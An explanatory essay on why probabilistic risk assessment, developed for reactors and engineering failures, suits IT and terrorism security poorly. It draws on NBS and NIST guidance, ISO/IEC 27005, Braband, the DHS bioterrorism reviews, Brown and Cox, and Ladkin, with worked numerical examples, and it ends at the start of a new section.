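# Why probabilistic risk assessment fits IT security poorly

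## What probabilistic risk assessment is and why it was carried over to IT security

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how dangerous a technical system is. An analyst lists the ways the system can fail, gives each a probability and a consequence, and combines them into a measure of risk. Engineers developed the method for missiles, chemical plants and above all nuclear reactors, where the accidents that matter most are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting past cases. Since the 1970s, governments and standards bodies have recommended simpler, related methods for protecting computers and data, and the leading standards still call for organisations to rate each possible incident by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Critics argue that the method suits IT security poorly because attackers, unlike failing equipment, choose their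 targets and methods.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

In 1981 the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick reduced the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer to "what can go wrong" is a scenario. If scenario 1 has probability p₁ and consequence c₁, and so on down the list, the simplest overall measure is the expected loss:

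risk = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Many analysts also keep the scenarios separate and plot how often losses exceed each size, because multiplying frequency by loss alone makes a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance look alike. Gatz, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Entwicklung eines generischen Risk Assessment Prozesses für schutzbedürftige IT-Systeme in Kernkraftwerken*, a German study of IT risk at nuclear plants.

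Analysts get the probabilities from two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could follow, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back to its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or".

Take an invented plant that needs electricity for cooling. Outside power fails on average once in ten years. A diesel generator should then start, and if it does not, a steam-driven pump should take over. A small fault tree covers the generator: it fails to start if its battery is flat or its fuel valve sticks. With a 1% chance of each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02. Suppose the pump fails one time in twenty. The event tree then has three ends:

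| After outside power fails | Frequency per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator starts | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | $10,000 | $980 |
| Generator fails, pump works | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0019 | $1 million | $1,900 |
| Generator and pump both fail | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001 | $500 million | $50,000 |

The total is $52,880 a year, and nearly all of it comes from an accident that the analyst expects once in 10,000 years and that nobody at the plant has ever seen. PRA is attractive mainly because it can estimate the risk of such a disaster from observed failures of parts such as batteries, valves and pumps.

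The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the two failures are independent. Suppose the generator and the pump stand in the same basement, which sometimes floods, so that the pump also fails half the time when the generator fails. The frequency of the worst case then rises tenfold, to 0.001 a year, and the expected loss rises to about $502,000, even though no component has become less reliable on its own.

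Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s while working on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. PRA became famous through the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The study used event trees and fault trees for two American reactors to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found the stated margins of error far too narrow, and early in 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island followed within weeks. It grew out of a small leak and operators' mistakes, a type of accident to which Rasmussen's team had given more weight than regulators had, and the method's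 reputation recovered. The study had left out sabotage, however, and Lewis's panel approved, on the ground that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence.

### What the numbers assume, and what they mean

Reliability engineering distinguishes random failures from systematic faults. A random failure has physical causes such as wear, and engineers can estimate its rate from many similar parts. If 20 of 1,000 identical disk drives fail each year, another drive of the same kind has about a 2% chance of failing within a year. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or code that is present in every copy and produces the same failure under the same conditions. For example, a program that stores years as two digits goes wrong on every machine that runs it when the century changes.

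Independence is the assumption that one event does not change the probability of another, as with the failures of two pumps in separate buildings on separate power supplies. Stationarity is the assumption that the process producing the events keeps the same statistical properties over time. Engineers who size a dam from a century of river levels assume the river will keep behaving as it has.

Probability has two interpretations, and much of the argument about IT security depends on which one a speaker means. Under the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar trials. If the generator has a 0.02 chance of not starting, it should fail to start about 20 times in 1,000 attempts, and anyone can check this by running enough tests.

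On the belief reading, a probability measures how confident a person is, given what that person knows. If an analyst gives a probability of 0.02 that a foreign intelligence service will break into a particular power company this year, this means roughly that the analyst would consider two cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the break-in happens. The number is not a count, because this year happens only once. Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of arithmetic, and over many forecasts one can check whether events rated at 2% happen about 2% of the time. But two well-informed analysts can hold different numbers without either having miscounted.

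Security standards mostly avoid the choice by using the word "likelihood" instead. The general risk-management definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its guidance, is deliberately broad. It covers any chance of something happening, whether people determine it "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively". Gatz and colleagues point out a further ambiguity. Assessors use the word for the chance that an event occurs, the chance that harm follows, and the chance that an attacker exploits a given weakness. Better defences lower some of these chances but not others, so an assessor who doesn't specify which one they mean gives little information.

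### From power cuts to embezzlers

The arithmetic reached computer security before Rasmussen's final report was published, so it more likely came from the older practice of insurers and engineers than from the reactor study. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (June 1974) advised US federal computer centres to put a dollar value on each potential loss, estimate the yearly probability of each threat, and multiply the two to get the annual loss expectancy. A centre would then buy a safeguard only if it cost less per year than the expected loss it removed.

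In the Bureau's worked example, a power failure, the analyst estimates that a one-hour cut has a yearly probability of 0.75 and costs $3,000. The figures are 0.31 and $21,000 for four hours, 0.10 and $67,000 for eight hours, and 0.09 and $260,000 for a day. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding the results gives an expected loss of $38,860 a year. The method works well for a hazard like this, as the Bureau noted, because people can quantify both the probability and the effect "with some precision". The guidelines dealt with physical threats and excluded hardware and software measures against unauthorised access to data. They referred analysts to the Army Corps of Engineers for the probability of floods and to a national information centre for earthquakes, but to the building manager, the security director and the federal protective service for intruders and vandals.

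The Bureau admitted that for human acts "there is no easy way to estimate probability of occurrence", but it tried anyway, using the example of an embezzler who tampers with payment programs. It assumed that a theft of 1% of a payment run would certainly be discovered, and that the embezzler would risk a false change at most once in every ten program changes. For three programs that pay out $20 million, $5 million and $200,000 per run, with 5, 10 and 25 changes due in the coming year, the expected losses are then $100,000, $50,000 and $5,000. The Bureau conceded that these figures might look improbable, and suggested that after further rounds of thought an analyst might cut the total from $155,000 to $20,000. That reduction, by a factor of nearly eight, would rest on judgment alone, with no new data. The Bureau claimed only a modest benefit from the exercise, "the value of disciplined thinking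 about risk".

Five years later the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) turned the procedure into something close to a lookup table. By then a directive from the White House budget office, Circular A-71, required agencies to carry out risk analyses. The new guideline, which adapted work by Robert Courtney of IBM, had analysts round everything to a factor of ten. An impact grade i stands for a loss of 10ⁱ dollars and a frequency grade f for 10^(f−3)/3 events a year, so that f = 1 is once in 300 years and f = 3 once in three years. The annual loss is then

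ALE = 10^(i+f−3) / 3

A $100,000 loss (i = 5) expected once in three years (f = 3) comes to about $33,000 a year.

The Bureau recommended using common sense to estimate the frequency of events with no history. In its example, between a hundred and a thousand people know that they could redirect a payment system's cheques to another address without much risk of discovery. Fraud must happen more often than once in thirty years and probably happens less often than once in ten days, which leaves once in three years or once in a hundred days. The Bureau advised choosing the lower frequency if only one or two hundred people know, and the higher if the number is nearer a thousand or if management tolerates petty dishonesty. These steps are sensible, but the resulting estimate is a degree of belief, and it is recorded in the same column as the frequency of power cuts.

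Agencies found the formula harder to apply than it looked. Boise State University's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter, recounts that risk analysis became central to federal efforts to secure data centres after the Privacy Act of 1974, but the guidelines offered little on how to do it. Textbooks still include the formula, now written as the yearly rate of an incident times the loss from a single one, and Gatz and colleagues still listed it among the steps of a quantitative assessment in 2026.

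### Likelihood in the standards now in force

Outside finance departments, graded scales largely replaced dollar figures, and "likelihood times impact" became the usual way to express the idea. The official guidance developed directly from the 1974 guidelines of the National Bureau of Standards. The Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), withdrew those guidelines only in February 2005, in favour of its *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002). In September 2012, NIST replaced that guide with its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1), which it lists as final with no successor. The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27005, and its current edition is the fourth, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022).

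Applying safety engineering's methods to IT security looked like a logical step because the two fields already had much in common. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), Jens Braband of the engineering company Siemens observes that security specialists use "threat" for what safety engineers call a hazard, and that the steps of the analysis look much the same. He adds that safety engineers already calculate residual failure probabilities for techniques that the two fields share, such as protection against transmission errors.

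There is also a practical reason to measure safety and security risk the same way, since an operator with one budget for monitoring and defence gets little help from two risk figures in different units. In *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security*, Draeger and Hahndel (2017) define safety as preventing a system from accidentally harming its surroundings, and security as protecting it from deliberate harm from outside. They still want one measure of risk for both, because real events can involve both. In 2014 intruders got into the control systems of a German steel mill, and the staff could no longer shut down a blast furnace.

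ISO/IEC 27005 adopted the structure of the safety calculation, but in the 2011 edition, which Braband quotes, likelihood "is used instead of the term 'probability' for risk estimation". The same edition lists ease of understanding as an advantage of qualitative analysis and dependence on a subjective choice of scale as a drawback. A common grid based on the standard combines five grades of likelihood, from "very unlikely" to "frequent", with five grades of business impact.

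NIST calls likelihood a "weighted risk factor", which assessors work out by asking how probable it is that a particular threat could take advantage of a particular weakness. Assessors first judge how likely it is that someone will start an attack or that an accident will occur, and then how likely it is that harm will result. These two judgments correspond to the threat and vulnerability terms in the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence. Assessors then combine the judgments, but NIST prescribes no rule for doing so.

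NIST has assessors estimate the likelihood of hardware faults, storms and human error from historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. For attacks, it has them consider the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. These describe a person or group, not a frequency, so the assessor has to use judgment to turn them into a grade such as "moderate" on the same scale used for storms.

NIST also describes how attackers respond to defences, which it calls "threat shifting". An adversary who notices a safeguard may wait, pick a less protected victim, commit more resources, or change its method of attack, and these responses "are not always predictable". NIST warns too that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement, and that the validity of any assessment is "bounded in time" because systems, missions and threats change. The guide therefore already includes much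 of what critics later argued, but as cautions around a procedure that still ends in estimates of likelihood and impact.

### The objection from railway signalling

Braband goes further than these cautions and concludes that, scientifically, "the probabilistic approach does not really apply to IT security". The conclusion concerns railway signalling, a field where PRA-style reasoning is familiar. Signalling is safety-critical, an authority has to approve it, and suppliers commonly have to support equipment for more than 25 years. Large operators also run tens of thousands of kilometres of track that they cannot afford to fence off completely, so somebody will always be able to reach part of the system.

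The objection has three parts. First, targeted attacks do not occur at random, though Braband does not claim this of opportunistic ones. Second, the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit are flaws in system or software engineering, which makes them systematic faults rather than random ones, whereas much of the data behind a safety calculation concerns parts that wear out. Third, past statistics, on which safety engineers often rely, offer poor support because the assessment can change as soon as somebody discovers a new vulnerability. A generator that fails to start 2% of the time will do much the same the next day, but a signalling computer with no known flaw may have a published one by then, even if nobody has touched it.

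Braband's fourth point, which concerns institutions more than theory, is that subjective probabilities are hard to deal with in a safety assessment, where lives are at stake and a safety authority must accept the result. In a business risk assessment, the aim is to find a good solution under uncertainty, and a company can act on its experts' degrees of belief if it likes. An applicant for safety approval can support a relay's failure rate with records of other relays, but has mainly expert opinion to support an estimate of the chance that someone will attack the interlocking (the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes) next year.

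## The argument from decision theory that attacks are not random

Braband's first objection, that targeted attacks do not occur at random, had already come up in a dispute over terrorism, where both sides explained their reasoning in far more detail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 federal agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and Congress urged the new department to work with the national laboratories to assess the risks it faced. The laboratories proposed PRA, as Brown and Cox (2011) recount in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Tony Cox, a risk consultant, think this was a mistake. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, look for the city that has prepared least, and they may also find out what the defender expects and plan around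 it.

### The product formula and the case for it

Analysts commonly write the risk of an attack as a product:

risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequence

The three terms are the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence. The bar means "given", so the vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if somebody attempts it. If there is a 2% chance that somebody attacks a substation this year, such an attack would succeed half the time, and success would cost $100 million, then the risk is $1 million a year.

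In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend this use of probability. They admit that the threat term is the hardest to estimate, but they think it can be estimated in principle. They adopt the belief interpretation, quoting the engineer George Apostolakis: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." On that view, a shortage of past attacks makes the estimate less certain but not meaningless. They add that experts who can't give an absolute figure can often still rank the possibilities. For example, an expert might judge a bomb that scatters hospital radioactive material more likely than a home-made nuclear weapon, because it is easier to build.

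They also argue that words are worse than numbers for expressing probability. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he had meant odds of 65–35 in favour, which was much higher than the department had assumed. Kent then asked the others who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

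Ezell and colleagues' central claim is that an analyst's estimate of the probability of an attack is conditional on present defences and on what the intelligence services know about terrorists' motives and abilities, just as a seismologist's estimate is conditional on the known faults and the record of past earthquakes. They grant that the conditions are harder to spell out for terrorists, but maintain that there is "no fundamental difference" in the type of conditioning. When the defences change, the analyst estimates again. For example, if airlines fit their aircraft with protection against shoulder-fired missiles, terrorists have less reason to use such missiles, and the analyst should lower that probability.

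This position is more flexible than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Ezell and colleagues count decision trees as a form of PRA, see promise in game theory, and say that no single method covers the whole subject. They also concede that an analyst can hardly ever know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision-makers the revised risk next to the original.

### Two committees review the department's models

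Ezell and colleagues were answering a specific criticism. In 2006 DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths from terrorist attacks. It then asked the National Research Council to review the work. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the resulting National Academies review, explains how the model worked. It followed a plot through 17 stages. The terrorists picked one of eight kinds of target, then one of the 28 agents, then one of nine ways to spread it, and so on up to the point where the authorities might detect the attack. Experts supplied the probabilities for each choice, and the software treated the choice as a random draw. A single agent could have as many as 350 million paths.

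The Department of Homeland Security took the method from nuclear safety. Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor, told the reviewers in August 2006 that carrying event trees over from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides in its *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008).

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's model and argued that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee wanted analysts to describe what terrorists want, can do and can see of the defences, and then work out which attack would serve them best. It noted that the model's probabilities came from past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and keep adjusting their tactics to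 any weakness they find. It also thought the department's calculation of repeated attacks was worthless, because a first attack would change every assumption in the model. It advised against basing decisions on the department's assessment until the department had corrected these and other faults, including plain mathematical errors.

However, when DHS asked about other ways of handling great uncertainty, such as fuzzy logic, the committee answered that probability theory was suited to the task and that no alternative was needed. It objected to the "exclusive use" of experts' subjective probabilities for terrorists' decisions.

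In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), five committee members, including Brown, illustrate the objection by imagining the method applied before September 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant.

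That illustration is weaker than it looks, because any single plot in a long list should have a small probability, and the small probabilities can still add up to a large total. The real problem is that the experts' probabilities may not reflect the attackers' preferences. Suppose terrorists could carry out any one of ten plots, nine of which would kill 10 people each and one of which would kill 1,000. If the analyst treats the ten as equally likely, the expected toll of an attack is 109. If the terrorists want to kill as many people as possible and know which plot is the worst, the expected toll is 1,000.

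DHS responded by commissioning a technical note from Barry Ezell and the decision analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt, who also reported the views of seven experts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism, among them John Garrick, who with Stanley Kaplan posed the three questions that define the method. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods while keeping the probabilities. The poll settles little, because the experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment and so answered a general question about PRA, and because the note cites work by four of the five who agreed. Bier and Haimes's reservation is also close to what the committee had actually written.

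A second committee, set up at the request of Congress, examined the department's methods more broadly in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It approved of breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but found that for terrorism the product of the three is "not an adequate calculation tool", because the terms depend on each other and a decision that changes one also changes the others. The committee accepted that analysts could in principle capture this dependence by estimating conditional probabilities and multiplying those, but it did not think they could represent how defence affects attack so simply. It also noted that Norman Rasmussen had warned in 1976 against assuming that deliberate human acts are random, as his reactor study had assumed failures to be.

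The same National Research Council committee judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, but found none of its other risk methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity. Natural hazards involve no adversary, but they also have long records against which modellers can check their predictions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of having little data.

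The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which distributes homeland security grants, lacked the staff to assess each applicant's vulnerability, so it set that term of the formula to 1 for all of them. In most programmes, it gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence a weight of 80%. Since consequence depended mainly on population, the committee concluded that the agency was, to a first approximation, using population as a stand-in for risk.

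### What goes wrong in the multiplication

Cox had already criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). Cox returned to the argument in *Risk Analysis of Complex and Uncertain Systems* (2009), objecting that analysts who use the formula do not adjust for correlations among its three terms, and that the resulting risks cannot simply be added across targets. For example, if two substations back each other up, losing one does little harm but losing both blacks out a city, so the sum of their separately calculated risks misses the main danger.

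Multiplying averages can rank risks in the wrong order when attacks are correlated with weak defences. Suppose two warehouses each face ten attempted burglaries a year. At the first, the guards are good on half the nights, when a burglar succeeds one time in ten, and poor on the other half, when a burglar succeeds nine times in ten. At the second, burglars succeed 70% of the time on any night. If burglars watch the first warehouse and come only on the bad nights, they succeed nine times there and seven times at the second. Multiplying the ten attempts by the average success rates, 50% and 70%, instead gives five successful burglaries at the first and seven at the second, which makes the second seem to need help more urgently.

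The formula is still correct in this example. The probability that an attack happens and succeeds equals P(attack) × P(success | attack) by the definition of conditional probability. The analyst's mistake was to use the success rate averaged over all nights, when the formula requires the rate on the nights when burglars come. To know the rate on those nights, the analyst has to know how burglars choose them.

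### When attackers can read the assessment

Brown and Cox take this further with attackers whose behaviour depends on the risk assessment itself. In their example, experts follow the recommendation of Ezell and colleagues and rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, according to how hard each would be to carry out. An attacker gets hold of the list and reasons that the defender has probably prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are probably too difficult, so the attacker chooses the third. The two attacks that the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero, and the same would be true of whichever two they had ranked first.

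A different attacker does not know which attack would work and trusts the defender's experts to know. This attacker picks the attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed once the defences are in place. Any ranking then comes true, even one drawn from a random number generator, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the experts knew anything.

The experts might write down the same list in both cases, but which attack is most likely depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the product formula does not include.

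These two examples apply only if the attacker knows the ranking, or can at least infer it from where the defender spends money. In the first case, only the ranking the attacker sees is bound to fail. A defender who knew the rule could keep a second, private list with the third attack at the top, and that list would be right. So a probability of attack exists in both cases, but the defender can't find it by comparing technical difficulties.

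The patient attacker poses a problem even without a leaked list. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when it reaches some threshold p. Brown and Cox point out that the probability of success given an attack then depends on p, so an assessor who doesn't know the attacker's patience can't fill in the vulnerability term. For example, suppose the daily chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Against the same target with the same defences, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits an average of two days and succeeds 75% of the time, while one with a threshold of 0.9 waits an average of ten days and succeeds 95% of the time.

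The threshold may also depend on the defender's estimate. Suppose the defender estimates the vulnerability at 0.6, and the attacker treats this as an upper limit, with every value from 0 to 0.6 equally likely. The attacker's best guess is then 0.3. If that becomes the threshold, the defender's estimate will always be twice the value that triggers an attack. Changing the estimate would not help the defender, because the attacker would halve the new one too.

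In its guide, NIST described waiting as one form of "threat shifting." An intruder who already has access to a company's network can wait until a holiday weekend, when few people are watching. The company's average protection over the year is then a poor predictor of how the attack will go.

### Two plans and one budget

In Brown and Cox's main example, the defender can go wrong even if the assessment stays completely secret. An attacker has two plans, A and B, and can carry out only one. Both sides know at the start that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and the defences reduce the damage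 but not the chance of success, so they don't affect which plan the attacker prefers.

Under a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B because it has the better odds, so the defender should protect B. This saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 if the defender splits the budget.

Now let the attacker do some research first. It shows for certain whether B would work, but nothing similar is possible for A. With probability 0.6, the attacker learns that B will work and carries it out successfully. With probability 0.4, the attacker learns that B will fail and turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are then:

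defending B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

splitting the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives. The conventional analysis correctly calculated the value of defending B, but it left out the 12% chance of a successful attack on the unprotected target. A defender relying on it would have expected 60,000 deaths after protecting B, when the correct figure is 180,000.

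Not all research has this effect. Suppose the attacker can only refine the estimates, so that B's chance of success turns out to be either 0.8 or 0.4 and A's either 0.35 or 0.25. B's worst result is still better than A's best, so the attacker always chooses B, and the defender should put everything into protecting B. Information that can't change a decision is worthless to the person making it, and here the defender can ignore it too.

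The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker will be able to find out. Brown and Cox list three pairs of attack probabilities, each of which fits everything the defender knows about the two plans. In the last of them, the attacker chooses A if research shows that both plans would work. The expected deaths follow from the same figures:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths, B defended | Expected deaths, budget split |
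|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(A later sentence in the paper must be mistaken in giving the chance of A as 1, where the list has 0.) Brown and Cox call such a collection an uncertainty set, meaning all the probability distributions that fit what the defender knows when the defender cannot single out one. The list omits the case in which the attacker could test A but not B, where the probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.7.

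Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that performs reasonably well across the whole set, for instance by robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss. In the table, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending B if the attacker learns nothing useful, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker can test both plans.

Their figures also don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. They base it on the 28% chance that the attacker then doesn't attack. Attempted attacks are least likely in that case, but the probability of a successful attack is 0.72, the same as when the attacker can test only B and higher than the 0.6 when the attacker can test neither. The attacker who can test both plans skips only attempts that would have failed.

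Attackers can often research a computer network's defences cheaply. An intruder who wants to get past a company's firewall can buy the same model and practise on it in private, so neither the company nor its risk assessor sees the failed attempts.

### When attackers' skill distorts the record

One might hope to avoid guesswork about attackers by collecting data on what they have done. Brown and Cox's last example shows how a large and accurate record can still point the wrong way. The figures are invented:

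| | Attacks of type A that succeeded | Attacks of type B that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row. Type A looks slightly more common than type B and about four times as likely to succeed, so the defender strengthens the protection against A. But both strong and weak attackers succeed more often with B. A's overall success rate is higher only because strong attackers made most of the A attempts, while weak attackers made nearly all the B attempts. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

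Suppose the new defences push the attackers from A to B. If each group keeps its own success rate, the 1,000 strong attackers and 100 weak ones will succeed about 919 times, compared with 505 before the defender did anything. Judging by the bottom row, the defender would have expected only about 120 of these 1,100 diverted attacks to succeed.

Simpson's paradox also occurs in data without adversaries, such as medical records in which doctors give one treatment mainly to the sickest patients. Analysts can deal with it by recording the missing factor, if they know what it is. This is harder in security because attackers have reason to conceal their skill, and they regroup when the defences change.

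In the example, though, it is odd that strong attackers tried B only 11 times and A 1,000 times if they knew that B worked nine times in ten. B may take more resources or do less damage, but then the defender should care about that as well. Or perhaps strong attackers used B only on the rare days when conditions were perfect, as the patient attacker would. In that case, the 91% rate would not hold for a thousand attackers who switched to B because the defender had blocked A. The example proves that the defender's pooled rates can mislead, but it doesn't establish that the attackers' separate rates would predict the effect of a new defence any better.

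### What the examples refute

Brown and Cox use probabilities to calculate their better answers. In the two-plan example, they get 576,000 by multiplying 0.6 by 800,000 and adding the product of 0.4, 0.3 and 800,000. An analyst could draw this calculation as an event tree with one extra branch for the result of the research. Brown and Cox object to models that leave out the attacker's information, but they "do not contend that modeling of the attacker's future information is impossible", and they mention decision trees and game trees as ways of doing it. Ezell and colleagues count decision trees as part of PRA, so the disagreement is partly about what the term covers.

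Someone committed to degrees of belief can handle the uncertainty set by adding a probability, r, that the attacker can test B. Suppose the only alternative is that the attacker can test neither plan. Defending B saves 540,000 lives in either case. Splitting the budget saves 480,000 if the attacker can't test B and 576,000 if the attacker can, for an average of 480,000 + 96,000r. The two options are equal when r = 0.625, so a defender who thinks r is at least that high should split the budget.

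The calculation is legitimate, but the decision now depends entirely on r. One expert might estimate it at 0.5 and another at 0.75, and they would recommend opposite defences. Brown and Cox would not ask for r at all. They recognise a long tradition that says a person can and should have a probability for every event, and they find its logic hard to fault for a single decision-maker. But they doubt that it works for someone who relies on advisers, when those advisers know less than the attacker.

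Ezell and his co-author Andrew Collins answered in a letter to the journal, which Brown and Cox quote in their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations already acknowledged in his own paper, and had missed the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account when they estimate probabilities. He also objected that Brown and Cox's "simple toy examples" did not prove that the alternatives would work on a problem of realistic size.

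Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot take account of what terrorists know if they don't know it themselves. More technically, they argue that if the attacker can distinguish situations that look the same to the defender, the probabilities of the attacker's actions may be "mathematically unmeasurable" from the defender's position. This means the defender can't work out what the attacker will do from the facts the defender can observe, but the defender can still average over the situations. In the two-plan example, Brown and Cox themselves give attack B a probability of 0.6, even though the defender never learns the result of the research. They can do that because they stipulated what research is possible and how likely each result is. Ezell's analysts could do the same if they knew as much, but for real terrorists they usually don't.

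Brown and Cox defend their toy examples by saying that one counterexample, however small, is enough to disprove a general claim. They are logically right, and their examples refute the idea that an analyst can safely treat an attacker like an earthquake. But Ezell and colleagues had also made a weaker claim, that expected loss is a "useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, and a method can be useful even if it fails in some cases. Refuting the weaker claim would require evidence of how often the formula misleads real defenders and whether they would do better with something else, which made-up examples can't provide. Brown and Cox reply that nobody has shown the formula to beat random choice, which fits the second committee's finding that the department's terrorism methods were untested. But neither their paper nor their rejoinder tests the alternatives against real attacks.

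Ezell also cited a forecasting system for international crises, built for the Pentagon's research agency, with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox respond by citing an evaluation by Sean O'Brien, who found that very crude models came close to those figures. Such a model mostly predicts that each country will go on as before, so it scores well but misses every new outbreak of conflict. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on how poorly experts forecast political events.

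### Can an attacker's motives have a probability?

Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer-based systems, makes a different objection. In *The Notion of Security Risk* (2017), he argues that an engineer shouldn't speak of a probability for the attacker's decision at all, rather than questioning whether the defender has the right one.

In this argument, a software flaw moves through five levels. At level 1, nobody knows the flaw exists. At level 2, somebody knows it exists but not what triggers it. At level 3, somebody knows which state of the system causes the harm but has no way to bring that state about. At level 4, there is an exploit, a working means of doing so. At level 5, the exploit is inside the system and only needs to run.

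Up to level 3, the system can reach the harmful state only by accident in ordinary use. Engineers can expect this to happen with a certain frequency, which Ladkin accepts as a probability in the usual sense. At level 4, harm depends on whether somebody with enough skill and motivation gets the exploit into the system, and at level 5 on whether somebody chooses to set it off. Ladkin argues that no engineering concept can supply the probability that this person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do some damage.

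An intruder can also make a measured failure rate useless. Ladkin gives the example of a device that cuts off a building's electricity when it detects a leakage current. Experience shows that the device malfunctions about once a year. An intruder who gets in through the smart meter could reprogram the device to malfunction, and could do so again the day after the owner resets or replaces it. A fault that the safety analysis expected once a year could then happen daily.

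Under the frequency interpretation, Ladkin has a strong case against putting a number on a particular person's decision, because nobody can repeat that person's year a thousand times. The case fails under the belief interpretation, because someone can still offer odds on what the person will do, and Ezell and colleagues would accept those odds as a valid probability. The two sides could agree on every fact about the attacker and still disagree about whether the decision has a probability.

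The example of the quarrel also doesn't prove enough about attackers as a group. Burglars act for private reasons, but insurers can still set premiums for burglary because the number of burglaries in a large city changes less from year to year than any one burglar's plans. A similar regularity could hold for opportunistic attacks on computers, where thousands of people try the same exploit on whatever they can reach. It would be of little use in estimating the risk from a single spy agency interested in a single power company. Ladkin's stronger point, which resembles Braband's about past statistics, is that these social factors can change while the engineering does not, so even a well-measured rate may not last.

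As a replacement, Ladkin proposes grading what an attacker could do. The assessor combines the severity of the possible harm with a five-level scale much like the one above, and notes whether the attack works from outside or requires a change inside the system, and whether it runs automatically or needs a person to trigger it. An engineer can establish most of this without guessing at anyone's motives. But the grade leaves out who might want to attack, so the same exploit against the same device, with the same possible harm, gets the same grade in an embassy and in a village hall. An owner who can fix only one of them this month will have to choose on other grounds.

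## The argument from reliability theory that vulnerabilities are systematic

Braband's second objection, that vulnerabilities are systematic faults, would hold even if attackers chose their targets at random. Reliability engineers have given software failure rates since the 1970s even though its flaws are systematic, and their justification makes it clearer what an attacker changes.

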